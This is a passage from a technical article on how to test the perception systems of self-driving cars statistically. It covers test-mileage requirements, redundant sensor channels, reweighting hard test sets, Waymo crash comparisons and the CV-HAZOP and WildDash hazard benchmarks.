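The first row uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. The second row allows for failures. The relative uncertainty of a count of $x$ events is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$, so an estimate to within 20% takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The third row is the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement in safety if the cars really are that much safer. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275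 million miles in the first row and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion in the third.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't prove before launch, by test driving alone, that their cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. The human benchmark also changes over time, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer.

The mileage figures are also based on the assumption that all miles are alike. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, pointed out that a comparison of two fleets is valid only if both drive in the same range of conditions, and equally often in each. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a developer can accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads. They also argue that changing one line of the planning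 software would require the developer to restart the count.

Perception has an advantage here because open-loop tests can reuse old recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept such tests for sensing because the car's actions have little effect on how its surroundings look. But counting misses requires reference data for every hour of recording, while a mileage count needs only a record of crashes.

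### Many frames, few trials

A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 in an hour, so a tester could collect 30 million in under 12 days of driving. But these frames are not independent trials. At 50 km/h the car moves less than half a metre between frames, so if the software misses a woman in dark clothes in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next for the same reason.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If a test contains $n$ frames in groups of $m$, and the outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, the frames carry about as much information as

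$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians in 40 frames each, and $\rho$ is 0.9. The 40,000 frames are then worth about 1,100 trials. If the software misses no one, the tester can claim a miss rate below about 1 in 370, not the 1 in 13,000 that a count of frames would suggest.

A better unit is the encounter, which begins when a road user the car has to take into account becomes visible and ends when the car has passed them. If a car has ten encounters an hour, the target of one dangerous miss in ten million hours becomes one in 100 million encounters, and the tester needs 300 million encounters without a dangerous miss. Encounters on the same street, on the same evening or with the same dirty lens are still not fully independent.

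In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), mathematicians at the University of Wuppertal, estimate how much data a direct test of perception would need. They estimate that human drivers on German roads travel at least 250 million kilometres per death they cause. In their most favourable case, one frame every 10 metres is enough, so covering that distance takes 25 billion frames. They multiply this by 3 under the rule of three, by 10 because they expect the public to demand more of machines than of people, and by 2 because perception should account for only half of the acceptable risk, which brings the total to 1.5 trillion frames.

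The result is 1.5 trillion labelled frames. At five minutes a frame and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Several of these factors are guesses, as Gottschalk and colleagues say, and one frame every 10 metres is dense sampling, because a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, with the same pedestrian still in view.

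### Two channels instead of one

Redundancy could reduce the amount of test data needed. If a car has two perception channels, each able to make it brake without the other, it overlooks a pedestrian only when both miss her. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one death per billion hours, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. They calculate that a direct test would take a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles. They say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough if the car had at least two independent subsystems to detect any object.

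Using two independent channels reduces the test data needed because each channel only has to meet the square root of the target hourly failure rate. If each fails about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a tester can show a rate of one in 32,000 hours with about 95,000 failure-free hours of data.

The same reasoning works for encounters. If each channel misses 1 encounter in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same encounter 1 time in 100 million, which is the target above. The tester then needs about 30,000 encounters to test each channel, rather than 300 million to test the pair together.

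Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects both at once, such as heavy spray. Both channels then miss about 1 encounter in a million, a hundred times more than independence predicts. In general, if each channel misses a share $p$ of encounters and their misses have correlation $\rho$,

$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)\approx p^2+\rho\,p$$

When $p$ is small, even a weak correlation adds more to the chance that both channels miss than the $p^2$ that independence would give. The table applies the formula to channels that each miss 1 in 10,000 encounters, at ten encounters an hour.

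| Correlation between misses | Both channels miss | Average time between joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10 million hours |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 100,000 hours |
| 0.24 | 1 in 42,000 | 4,200 hours |
| 0.58 | 1 in 17,000 | 1,700 hours |
| One channel only | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 hours |

The values 0.24 and 0.58 come from experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues. They trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and measured how often both failed on the same image. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate images reduced the correlation to 0.58, while using different network designs made almost no difference. On small colour photographs, the correlation was 0.65 even with separate images and different designs.

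Giving each network a separate view helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was 0.24. Training the networks to make different mistakes could also lower the correlation, but pushing it far down made them much less accurate.

Handwritten letters are very different from traffic scenes. The networks also made errors on at least a tenth of the images in most of these tests, and such frequent errors may overlap differently from misses that happen once in 10,000 encounters. Gottschalk and colleagues say their results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically. Few measurements of this kind exist for real road sensors, so the correlation that matters most for this argument remains largely unknown.

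There are good reasons to doubt that it is close to zero. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that fusion software often assumes that sensors degrade independently. This assumption is reasonable when low sun blinds a camera but doesn't affect the radar. It fails when a software fault freezes or delays the data before fusion, or when a calibration error shifts the sensors' positions relative to each other while each still appears healthy.

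In the Tempe crash, radar and lidar shared the software that kept discarding the woman's tracking history. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) similarly objects to designs that merge all the sensors into a single channel, because overlapping fields of view do not make the sensing independent. It recommends separate channels that can each drive the car safely, such as one using only radar and lidar.

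If either of two separate channels can trigger the brakes, however, the car brakes for the false detections of both. A tester who wants to rely on the channels' independence also has to prove it. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. In the example here, it would take about 270 million encounters, compared with 300 million for the direct test.

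A second channel is still worth having, since it reduces misses by a factor of 100 even with the shared cause. But it does not make it possible to prove a rate of 1 in 100 million with a small amount of test data. It is more practical to use limited testing to look for shared causes, by testing both channels in the spray, glare or fog most likely to make them fail.

### From a hard test set to the road

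A test set full of difficult conditions finds failures faster, but its failure rate is higher than the rate on the road. Suppose a system misses 5% of pedestrians in fog and 0.1% otherwise, and 1% of its encounters with pedestrians happen in fog. It would miss about 0.15% of pedestrians on the road, but 2.55% in a test set where half of the cases are in fog.

| | Miss rate | Share on the road | Share in the test set |
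|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5% | 1% | 50% |
| No fog | 0.1% | 99% | 50% |
| Overall miss rate | | 0.149% | 2.55% |

The same system has a rate 17 times higher on the test set than on the road. But a test set without any fog would give 0.1%, understating the road rate by a third.

The tester can correct for this by weighting each condition by its exposure, which is its share of real encounters:

$$r_{\text{road}}=\sum_c w_c\,r_c=0.01\times5\%+0.99\times0.1\%=0.149\%$$

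Here $r_c$ is the miss rate in condition $c$ and $w_c$ is the exposure. Because the result depends on these weights, the same test results would give a road rate of 0.247% in a city where 3% of encounters happen in fog, and 0.110% where 0.2% do. A developer can estimate these shares from its fleet's logs, but an outsider usually has to estimate them from weather records and traffic counts. The share of hours with fog is not quite the share of encounters that happen in fog, since fewer people may be walking then.

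Even with correct weights, the fog in the test set must resemble fog on the road. If the tester sought out the thickest fog, the 5% figure is too high, and no single weight for fog will correct it. Dividing fog into thin and thick, day and night, or wet and dry roads helps, but the number of groups grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, and hardly anyone knows how common each one is.

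A hard test set can also estimate the overall miss rate less precisely than a random sample of the same size. Of 10,000 encounters chosen at random from the road, about 100 would be in fog, with perhaps five misses. A set of the same size that is half fog would have about 250 misses in fog, enough to estimate the rate in fog precisely. But two-thirds of misses on the road happen outside fog, and this set has only about half as many encounters there. After the results are reweighted to match road conditions, the standard error of the overall rate is about 0.044 percentage points, slightly worse than the 0.039 for the random sample. Hard test sets are therefore good for finding weaknesses and comparing systems in a given condition, but random samples are still needed to estimate the overall rate.

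Reweighting also can't account for conditions that nobody thought to include in the test set. Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 involves an unusual object that the system always misses, and the test set contains no such object. These misses alone would make the miss rate 1,000 times the target of 1 in 100 million.

### What crash records add

Once driverless cars carry passengers, their everyday driving provides a sample with the right mix of conditions, at least for the places where they operate. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so it was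 the only company whose crash rate the researchers could calculate.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or occurred under manual control, which left 736. Many of these were trivial, and human drivers rarely report trivial crashes, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Including doubtful cases, 159 crashes met that test, and 64 of the 159 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

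Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, again leaving out motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's own analysis, which uses different methods, gives 0.02 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, against 0.22 for human drivers.

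This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often over that period. The researchers made the judgements independently, but the crash descriptions and the mileage came from the company. The study has other limits, most of which Teoh and colleagues set out themselves:

- Judging from a short and often redacted description whether someone would have called the police is subjective.
- The human figures cover wider areas than Waymo's. For San Francisco, they include Oakland.
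- Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, which partly explains why crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.
- The results may not hold for other companies or for cities that Waymo enters later.

There is less evidence about pedestrians and cyclists, the people it is most important for perception to detect. The 64 crashes include one with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The pedestrian crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers, but the uncertainty interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher. The cyclist crash rate was 19% higher, with an even wider interval. No one died, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

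The study also can't show how well the cars perceived the road. Teoh and colleagues recorded the type of each crash and whether the Waymo car was the main contributor, but not what its software detected. They judged that this was true of five of the 64 crashes and may have been true of another five. In 28 crashes, the Waymo car was standing still just before the impact. Perception failures don't always cause crashes. A car may miss a pedestrian who stays on the kerb, or detect something late but avoid it by driving cautiously. In 13 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. A false detection could have made the Waymo car brake unnecessarily in some of these, but only its logs would show that.

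Of Waymo's crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may cope less well at night, or they may just drive more at night. No one has published the mileage by lighting or weather needed to tell which.

At an average of 25 mph, 50 million miles takes two million hours. Even if every dangerous miss had led to a recorded crash, and no crashes had been recorded, the rule of three would only have put the rate of dangerous misses below about one in 670,000 hours. Demonstrating the target rate of one in ten million hours would take 15 times as many miles, about 750 million, and the perception software would have to stay the same throughout.

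## How is a hard test set built?

A random hour of driving contains little fog or glare and perhaps no unusual objects, so testers have to look for them. If they collect whatever looks difficult, they will miss the difficulties they haven't thought of. Some researchers therefore start with a systematic list of conditions that can cause errors in camera-based perception, then search for images of each one.

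WildDash, a set of dashcam images from the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, is a well-documented example of a hard test set. Its first version has only 226 images, but its makers published their reasons for most of their choices, and results that show where the approach has problems.

### A checklist borrowed from chemical plants

Chemical engineers use hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) to work out how a plant could fail. They divide the plant into parts, list the parameters that describe each part, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For a pipe, this produces phrases such as "no flow" and "reverse flow". Experts then decide what each phrase could mean in practice and what consequences it would have.

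*Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) describes how Zendel and his colleagues at AIT applied this method to computer vision. In their version, CV-HAZOP, information is what flows. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, reflects off objects and enters a lens. A sensor turns it into digital data, which an algorithm interprets. Information can be lost or distorted at every stage.

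The researchers divided this chain into seven parts with 52 parameters in total and combined each parameter with each of 17 guide words, which gives 884 combinations. The table shows simplified versions of a few of the resulting entries.

| Part and parameter | Guide word | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | Brightly lit objects are overexposed |
| Medium, particles | Faster | Fast-moving particles blur and hide the scene |
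| Objects, reflectance | Close | The algorithm takes a large reflection for a real scene |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | The algorithm confuses identical objects in a regular pattern |
| Lens, aperture | Where else | The algorithm takes a ghost image from inside the lens for an object |

At least three people independently worked through each part of the chain and then compared their results. The work took a year and produced 947 entries. There are more entries than combinations because one combination can have several meanings. The current checklist has 1,470 entries.

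These entries are visual hazards, meaning conditions that can degrade perception, whether or not the road situation is dangerous. Low sun over an empty street counts as one, but a child running into the road in good light does not, although that is far more dangerous.

Testers can also use the checklist to measure what an existing dataset leaves out. Six experts went through the 947 entries for stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing the images from two cameras. They judged 552 entries irrelevant and 106 impossible to check from the images alone, which left 289. They looked for those 289 hazards in three popular stereo datasets. KITTI, the only one of the three recorded on roads, contained 76 of them, or 26%. The other two contained 57 and 34. All three lacked many effects from multiple light sources, the medium or the sensor.

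To test whether the listed hazards cause errors, the researchers outlined examples in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. The algorithms made more errors inside the outlines than in randomly placed areas of the same size. The difference was statistically significant for all six algorithms combined, but not for one of the newer ones. A hazard that causes errors in older software may therefore be a poor test of newer software.

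The experiment also exposed a problem with reference data, which is often hardest to get reliably where testers need it most. KITTI's distances come from a laser scanner, and reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials interfere with the scanner too. The scanner provided reference values for 46% of the pixels in the whole images, but only 37% of those inside the outlined areas.

### From the checklist to 226 images

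In *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) used the checklist to build a new test set. They first defined the task, because whether a condition is a hazard depends on the task. The algorithm receives one colour image from a forward-facing camera and must label every pixel as, for example, road, person, car or sky. Most of the labels come from Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes recorded mainly in German cities.

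Next they filtered the checklist. Since the algorithm receives only a single image, they dropped most of the hazards that involve time, such as a lamp that flickers from frame to frame. They rewrote the remaining entries to fit the task.

They would have liked to test every remaining hazard separately, but real recordings rarely provide enough examples of each. The cause of an effect is also often unclear from the image, since a blurred picture may come from a moving camera or a badly focused one. They therefore grouped hazards with similar effects into ten clusters:

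- *blur*, including damage from image compression
- *coverage*, where snow, leaves or unusual markings change the look of the road
- *distortion* from the lens
- *hood*, where the car's own bonnet is in view
- *occlusion*, where another object or the edge of the image cuts something off
- *overexposure*, including glare
- *underexposure*, including night scenes
- *particles*, such as fog, rain and snow in the air
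- *windscreen*, with dirt, raindrops or reflections on the glass
- *variations*, meaning unusual examples of a familiar class

The images came from dashcam videos on YouTube whose owners had released them under an open licence or given permission. Each video had to face forwards, show at least one hazard and include some frames from before and after the hazard. The researchers tried to mix countries, seasons, types of road and driving situations, and ended up with about 1,800 candidate frames.

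They then rated each frame as "none", "low" or "high" for each of the ten clusters. A hazard counted as high if it clearly affected large parts of the image or changed how people or vehicles looked. From these ratings they chose a varied set that covered every cluster. They published 70 images with their reference labels and kept the labels of another 141 hidden. The hidden part also includes 15 images of a special kind, for a total of 156.

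Dashcam videos contain no lidar or radar data, so WildDash can only test software that works from a camera image. The footage also doesn't come from any particular self-driving car's cameras, so a company can object that its own cameras never produce such heavily compressed images.

Labelling images from all over the world raised further questions. The Cityscapes labels have no class for a motorised rickshaw, for example, so the researchers labelled it as a motorcycle, or as a truck if its main purpose is to carry goods. Software that calls it a car therefore loses points, even if it has located the vehicle perfectly.

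### Images with no right answer

The 15 special images are negative test cases, meaning inputs outside the system's task. Five are altered street scenes, including one that is upside down and one with inverted colours. Another five show noise or almost nothing, such as a white wall or a black image with an error message. The last five are ordinary pictures of things other than real streets: clouds, an anthill, a group of people indoors, an aquarium and a toy road.

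Given an image of an aquarium, the software should report that it can't give a reliable answer. Most benchmarks don't reward this. Cityscapes scoring ignores any area that the labellers marked as unknown, so software loses no points for labelling such an area as road. Elsewhere in the image, software may earn points by guessing but never by reporting that it can't answer. Developers who optimise for such a score end up with software that always gives an answer.

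For each pixel in a negative case, WildDash accepts either "invalid" or the label that would be correct if someone took the altered scene at face value. An upside-down street, for example, is outside the task, but software that correctly labels the upside-down cars has done nothing wrong. A good negative score can therefore come from marking the scene as invalid or from labelling it correctly. A car's designer would want to know which, because the planner needs a warning in the first case and a usable scene in the second.

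A weakness that shows up on a close-up of an anthill, which few cars will ever encounter, might also show up when a camera fails and sends a black image or pure noise. The test covers only whether the system detects that the camera's images are useless. To respond safely, the car must also slow down, stop or rely on other sensors.

### What the first models scored

Zendel and colleagues trained the same network design on three sets of images. The first was Cityscapes. The second was a similar number of images, about 3,500, from Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide collection of street-level images. The third was all 20,000 labelled Mapillary images that were publicly available. The table gives the mean IoU of each trained network on a scale from 0 to 100.

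| Training data | Cityscapes | Mapillary | Hidden WildDash images | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 63.8 | 30.3 | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| Mapillary, similar number of images | 44.8 | 50.2 | 27.4 | 12.9 |
| Mapillary, all public images | 46.3 | 52.3 | 29.8 | 27.4 |

The model with the highest score on Cityscapes had by far the lowest on WildDash. The variety of the training images explains more of this gap than their number. Replacing the Cityscapes images with a similar number of Mapillary images raised the WildDash score by 12 points, while adding the rest of Mapillary raised it by only another 2.4. But on the negative cases, the additional images more than doubled the score.

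The fall from 63.8 to 15.4 doesn't measure the effect of bad visibility alone, because WildDash also has unfamiliar countries, cameras and vehicles. On images without a particular hazard, the best model scored between 26 and 33, still far below its 52.3 on Mapillary. Its score also varied by road type, from 19.6 in tunnels to 24.5 on motorways and 36.6 at roundabouts. These models date from 2018, so their scores are weak evidence of what current perception software can do.

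### How much harm does each hazard do?

The severity ratings make it possible to compare images with and without a given hazard. WildDash condenses the comparison into an *impact score*, the share of performance that a hazard appears to cost. Zendel and colleagues give this formula:

$$r=1-\frac{\min(\text{low},\text{none})}{\max(\text{low},\text{high})}$$

Each word stands for the mean IoU on the images with that severity. The formula does not produce the paper's own results. For overexposure, the model scored 32.2 on unaffected images, 23.5 at low severity and 17.0 at high severity. The printed formula gives $1-23.5/23.5=0$, no impact at all, while the paper reports 0.47. WildDash's website has a different version, which is equivalent to

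$$r=1-\frac{\min(\text{low},\text{high})}{\max(\text{none},\text{low})}$$

and gives $1-17.0/32.2=0.47$. It reproduces the whole table apart from a rounding difference of 0.01 for the windscreen, so the formula in the paper is almost certainly a misprint.

| Hazard | None | Low | High | Published impact | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
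| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Hood | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Blur | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Variations | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Coverage | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

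The rows for blur and coverage follow the reprint in Zendel's dissertation. They are swapped in text extracted from the conference version, but the reprint's order fits the paper's remark that blur has a high impact.

The corrected formula is still flawed because it can never give a negative impact. The smaller of "low" and "high" is at most "low", and the larger of "none" and "low" is at least "low", so the fraction is at most 1. Coverage has an impact of 0.08 even though the model did best on images with heavy road coverage. Occlusion also appears to do some harm, even though the model did worst on images without it.

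Chance differences between the groups also raise the score. Suppose a hazard has no effect, so the true mean IoU is 29 in all three groups, but each measured value varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The formula would still give an average impact of about 0.07. Four of the ten published values are below 0.10, so they may be due to chance alone.

The noise could well be that large, because the groups are small. Zendel and colleagues do not give the group sizes, but 8.2% of frames in the later and larger WildDash 2 have heavy overexposure, and the same share of 141 images would be about 12. Performance falls steadily across the three overexposure groups, which makes a real effect plausible, but about 12 images are too few to tell whether heavy overexposure reduces performance by a third or by half.

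Hazards also tend to occur together. A tunnel, for example, is dark, has plain walls with little texture, and makes glare at the exit more likely. If many of the underexposed images come from tunnels, the comparison attributes errors to darkness when the walls may have caused them. The particles cluster mixes fog and heavy rain with light snowfall, so its tiny impact may be the average of a severe hazard and a harmless one. The researchers planned to split this cluster.

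### Twenty times as many images

The second version addressed some of these problems. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) presents WildDash 2, which has 5,032 images from more than 150 countries. The labels of 776 images are hidden, and 144 of those images are negative cases, including drone footage, paintings of street scenes and an indoor volleyball match.

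WildDash 2 mainly tests *panoptic segmentation*, in which the software labels every pixel and also separates individual people and vehicles. The score, *panoptic quality* (PQ), combines how well the shapes match with how many objects the software finds:

$$\text{PQ}=\frac{\text{sum of the IoUs of all matched objects}}{\text{matches}+\frac{1}{2}\,\text{false detections}+\frac{1}{2}\,\text{missed detections}}$$

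A predicted object matches a real one if their IoU is above 0.5. If four pedestrians are matched with an average IoU of 0.75, and there are two false detections and one missed detection, PQ is $3.0/5.5\approx 0.55$.

The researchers compared a model trained only on Mapillary with the same model after further training on a mix of Mapillary and public WildDash 2 images. The extra training raised its PQ on the hidden images from 37.6 to 42.2 and its negative score from 17.1 to 21.1, but lowered its PQ on Mapillary from 35.1 to 34.1.

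They also tested each hazard's effect for statistical significance, using the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares how individual image scores rank in two groups. The resulting p-value is the probability of a difference in ranking at least as large as the one observed if the hazard had no effect. The table gives the loss in PQ for each hazard, with the p-value in brackets.

| Hazard | Frames with high severity | Loss, Mapillary only | Loss after further training |
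|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10.6% | 46.6% (0.0002) | 21.0% (0.0008) |
| Particles | 1.9% | 30.0% (0.0007) | 14.8% (0.0595) |
| Windscreen | 4.1% | 28.7% (0.0015) | 26.3% (0.0028) |
| Underexposure | 6.7% | 28.4% (0.0003) | 11.0% (0.0057) |
| Blur | 6.0% | 22.6% (0.0028) | 15.5% (0.0588) |
| Overexposure | 8.2% | 15.7% (0.0060) | 6.7% (0.0595) |
| Variations | 0.5% | 12.3% (0.1502) | 6.1% (0.1115) |
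| Hood | 18.9% | 8.8% (0.0694) | 6.3% (0.0191) |
| Occlusion | 41.0% | 3.3% (0.0202) | 2.6% (0.1165) |
| Distortion | 0.1% | 0.0% (0.0967) | 0.0% (0.0914) |

Seven of the ten hazards pass the usual 5% threshold for the first model, but only four do for the second. The order is very different from 2018, when overexposure did the most damage and particles and coverage were near the bottom. The two tables do not contradict each other, because they use different models, metrics and images. But a developer who had concluded from the 2018 table that snow on the road hardly matters would have been misled.

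Some groups remain very small. If the hidden street scenes have the same mix as the whole dataset, about 12 of the 632 show heavy rain, snow or fog in the air, three show very unusual people or vehicles, and at most one has strong lens distortion. The first WildDash included a few artificially distorted images to fill that last gap. The second uses only real images, and its public sources contained almost none with strong distortion.

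Further training roughly halved the losses from coverage, particles, overexposure and unusual variations, but barely changed the loss from dirty or reflective windscreens. A developer could use that result to decide what to work on next. It is less useful as independent evidence because the model had by then trained on about 3,600 images from the same collection, chosen by the same people in the same way.

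Breaking the score down by hazard can also show differences between systems with similar overall scores. Two entries on an undated WildDash leaderboard score 27.8 and 27.4 overall. The first loses 22% of its performance when there are particles in the air, and the second loses 42%. The first might be the better choice for a snowy city, but the difference is based on so few images that it may not be reliable.

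The overall score also includes the negative cases, which WildDash weights by their share of the hidden set, 18.6%. That share, like the share of fog in a hard test set, depends on what the testers chose to include, not on how often a car's camera fails or shows something outside its task.

Going through so many labels also revealed errors in older datasets. Under Mapillary's rules, pickups should be labelled as trucks, but the researchers found 2,654 labelled as cars. Software that correctly labels these pickups as trucks loses points in a test that uses the wrong labels.

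### Other ways to get hard cases

WildDash spreads its images over ten kinds of hazard, so it has few images of each. Other test sets concentrate on one kind or create the difficulty artificially.

**Unusual objects.** CODA collects real street scenes with objects that rarely appear in the training data of standard detectors. SegmentMeIfYouCan tests whether the software can mark the pixels that belong to an unknown object, without naming it. Such tests can show whether a car would detect a sofa on the motorway, a case that a benchmark with ten fixed classes can't represent.

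*Panoramic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2025), which introduces two test sets of 360-degree images, uses two common scores. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that the software wrongly marks as unusual when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unusual ones. AuPRC is average precision calculated over pixels.

Suppose an image has a million pixels, of which 1,000 belong to a lost tyre. With an FPR95 of 5%, the software marks 950 pixels of the tyre and about 50,000 pixels of road, trees and sky. Fewer than 2% of the marked pixels belong to the tyre, and a car that braked for every marked pixel could hardly drive. AuPRC exposes this problem because it takes precision into account.

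These test sets can be very small. Road Anomaly, a set from 2019 that the paper lists for comparison, has 60 test images. By the rule of three, even a perfect result on 60 independent images would only show that the software fails on fewer than about 5% of similar ones. A four-legged robot, rather than a car, recorded the images for one of the new sets. *WayPOP* (2026) extends the task to video, where the software has to find unknown objects and follow them from frame to frame.

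**Recordings in bad weather.** ACDC contains about 4,000 European street scenes in fog, rain, snow or darkness, together with images of the same places in normal conditions. These pairs make it easier than in WildDash to separate the effects of weather from those of location, although traffic and parked cars will still differ between visits. Seeing Through Fog adds lidar and radar to the camera images, so testers can check whether the sensors fail together. Both datasets are limited to the weather the researchers happened to get, and neither shows how a system would perform on roads unlike the ones they drove.

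**Artificial corruptions.** A tester can also add blur, noise or fog to an ordinary image by computer. Dong and colleagues did this in 2023 for camera and lidar data in several driving datasets. The street, the pedestrians and the reference labels stay the same, so any drop in the score must come from the corruption. The tester can increase the fog step by step until the software fails, which Zendel and colleagues consider the ideal form of hazard testing.

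Edited recordings can be unrealistic. Real rain also makes the road reflect headlights, puts drops on the lens and changes how people dress and walk. If the tester adds fog to the camera image without matching it in the lidar data, the test contains a situation that can't occur. Pasted-in objects can have unnatural edges, which the software may detect instead of the object. Zendel and colleagues add that computers can imitate some changes, but that differences between places have to come from real recordings.

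**Simulated scenes.** In a simulator, testers can place a child behind a parked van as often as they like, with reference data that is correct to the pixel. But the images have their own bias, and a failure may come from how the simulator draws skin or wet asphalt. *Dash2Sim* (2026) tries to narrow the gap between simulated and real images by turning ordinary dashcam videos, the same raw material WildDash uses, into closed-loop simulations. However, in a simulation built from a single video, everything the camera did not record is invented.

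A tester can combine these methods, first using corruptions to find out with little effort which conditions deserve attention, then using real recordings to check whether the software fails in those conditions on the road.

### Cases chosen because a model failed

A quick way to collect hard cases is to run a detector on a large archive and keep the cases it gets wrong. Many of these will be hard for other detectors too, but the resulting test set is unfair to the detector used to select them.

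Suppose several detectors each miss 1,000 of the same 100,000 pedestrians, so all are equally good. The tester builds a hard test set from the 1,000 that detector A missed. The overlaps between the detectors' misses in this example are invented.

| Detector | Missed, all pedestrians | Missed, selected pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100% |
| A's design, trained again and no better | 1% | 60% |
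| B, with similar training data | 1% | 30% |
| C, with unrelated errors | 1% | 1% |

On the selected set, C appears a hundred times better than A. The set leaves out nearly all of the pedestrians that C misses, because A detected them. The second row shows how the set can mislead anyone checking a repair. The developer can retrain the same design from a different random starting point, improve nothing and still report that 40% of the failures are gone.

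Testers can avoid this by using the failures only to decide what kinds of new images to collect. If A missed several people behind a wet windscreen, testers can collect new images of people behind wet windscreens without running A on them first. They can also pool the failures of several very different detectors, or exclude from the ranking the detector whose failures were used to choose the cases. WildDash avoids the worst of the problem because people chose its images by visible condition, before any detector had been run on them.

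Human selection is also biased, because people choose what looks hard to people and tend to choose mostly hard cases. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) tests three vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh. The models were right 88.0% to 89.2% of the time when asked whether a scene contained a hazard. However, 445 of the 500 images do contain one, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 89.0%. When asked to name the type of hazard, the models were right only 27.6% to 38.2% of the time.

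Such a set has only 55 harmless scenes, so it can't measure false alarms well. A car that detected hazards everywhere would score well on it but brake constantly on the road. Adding ordinary scenes from the same streets would fix this and give testers a baseline for the hard ones.

Software can help with the search, although it has the same difficulty. Zendel and colleagues trained classifiers to rate the ten hazards, and for six of them this cut the work of finding suitable frames by a factor of about ten. The classifiers work for familiar conditions such as darkness, but not for the strange vehicles that a tester most needs help to find. The classifier for unusual variations was right on 94.4% of 1,061 held-out frames, but 94.0% of those frames had no unusual variation, and it recognised none of the four frames with a severe one.

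### Hazards that nobody has listed

With a checklist, testers can report what share of the known hazards their data covers, for instance 26%, but that figure doesn't account for hazards missing from the list. CV-HAZOP began with 947 entries and has since gained more than 500. Some of the new entries may only divide old ones more finely, but the growth is a reason to doubt that any version is complete.

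Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch already have a mark. Testers can do the same with two teams that list hazards independently. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

If two teams' lists have 60 and 50 entries, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 100. The teams have found 80 between them, so about 20 are missing. CV-HAZOP's procedure, in which several people worked through each part separately, would suit this calculation.

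The estimate will usually be too low, because some hazards are easier to think of than others. Both teams will list glare and fog, but both may miss a truck carrying traffic lights. If the obvious hazards raise the overlap from 30 to 40, the estimated total falls to 75 and the estimated number missing falls to five.

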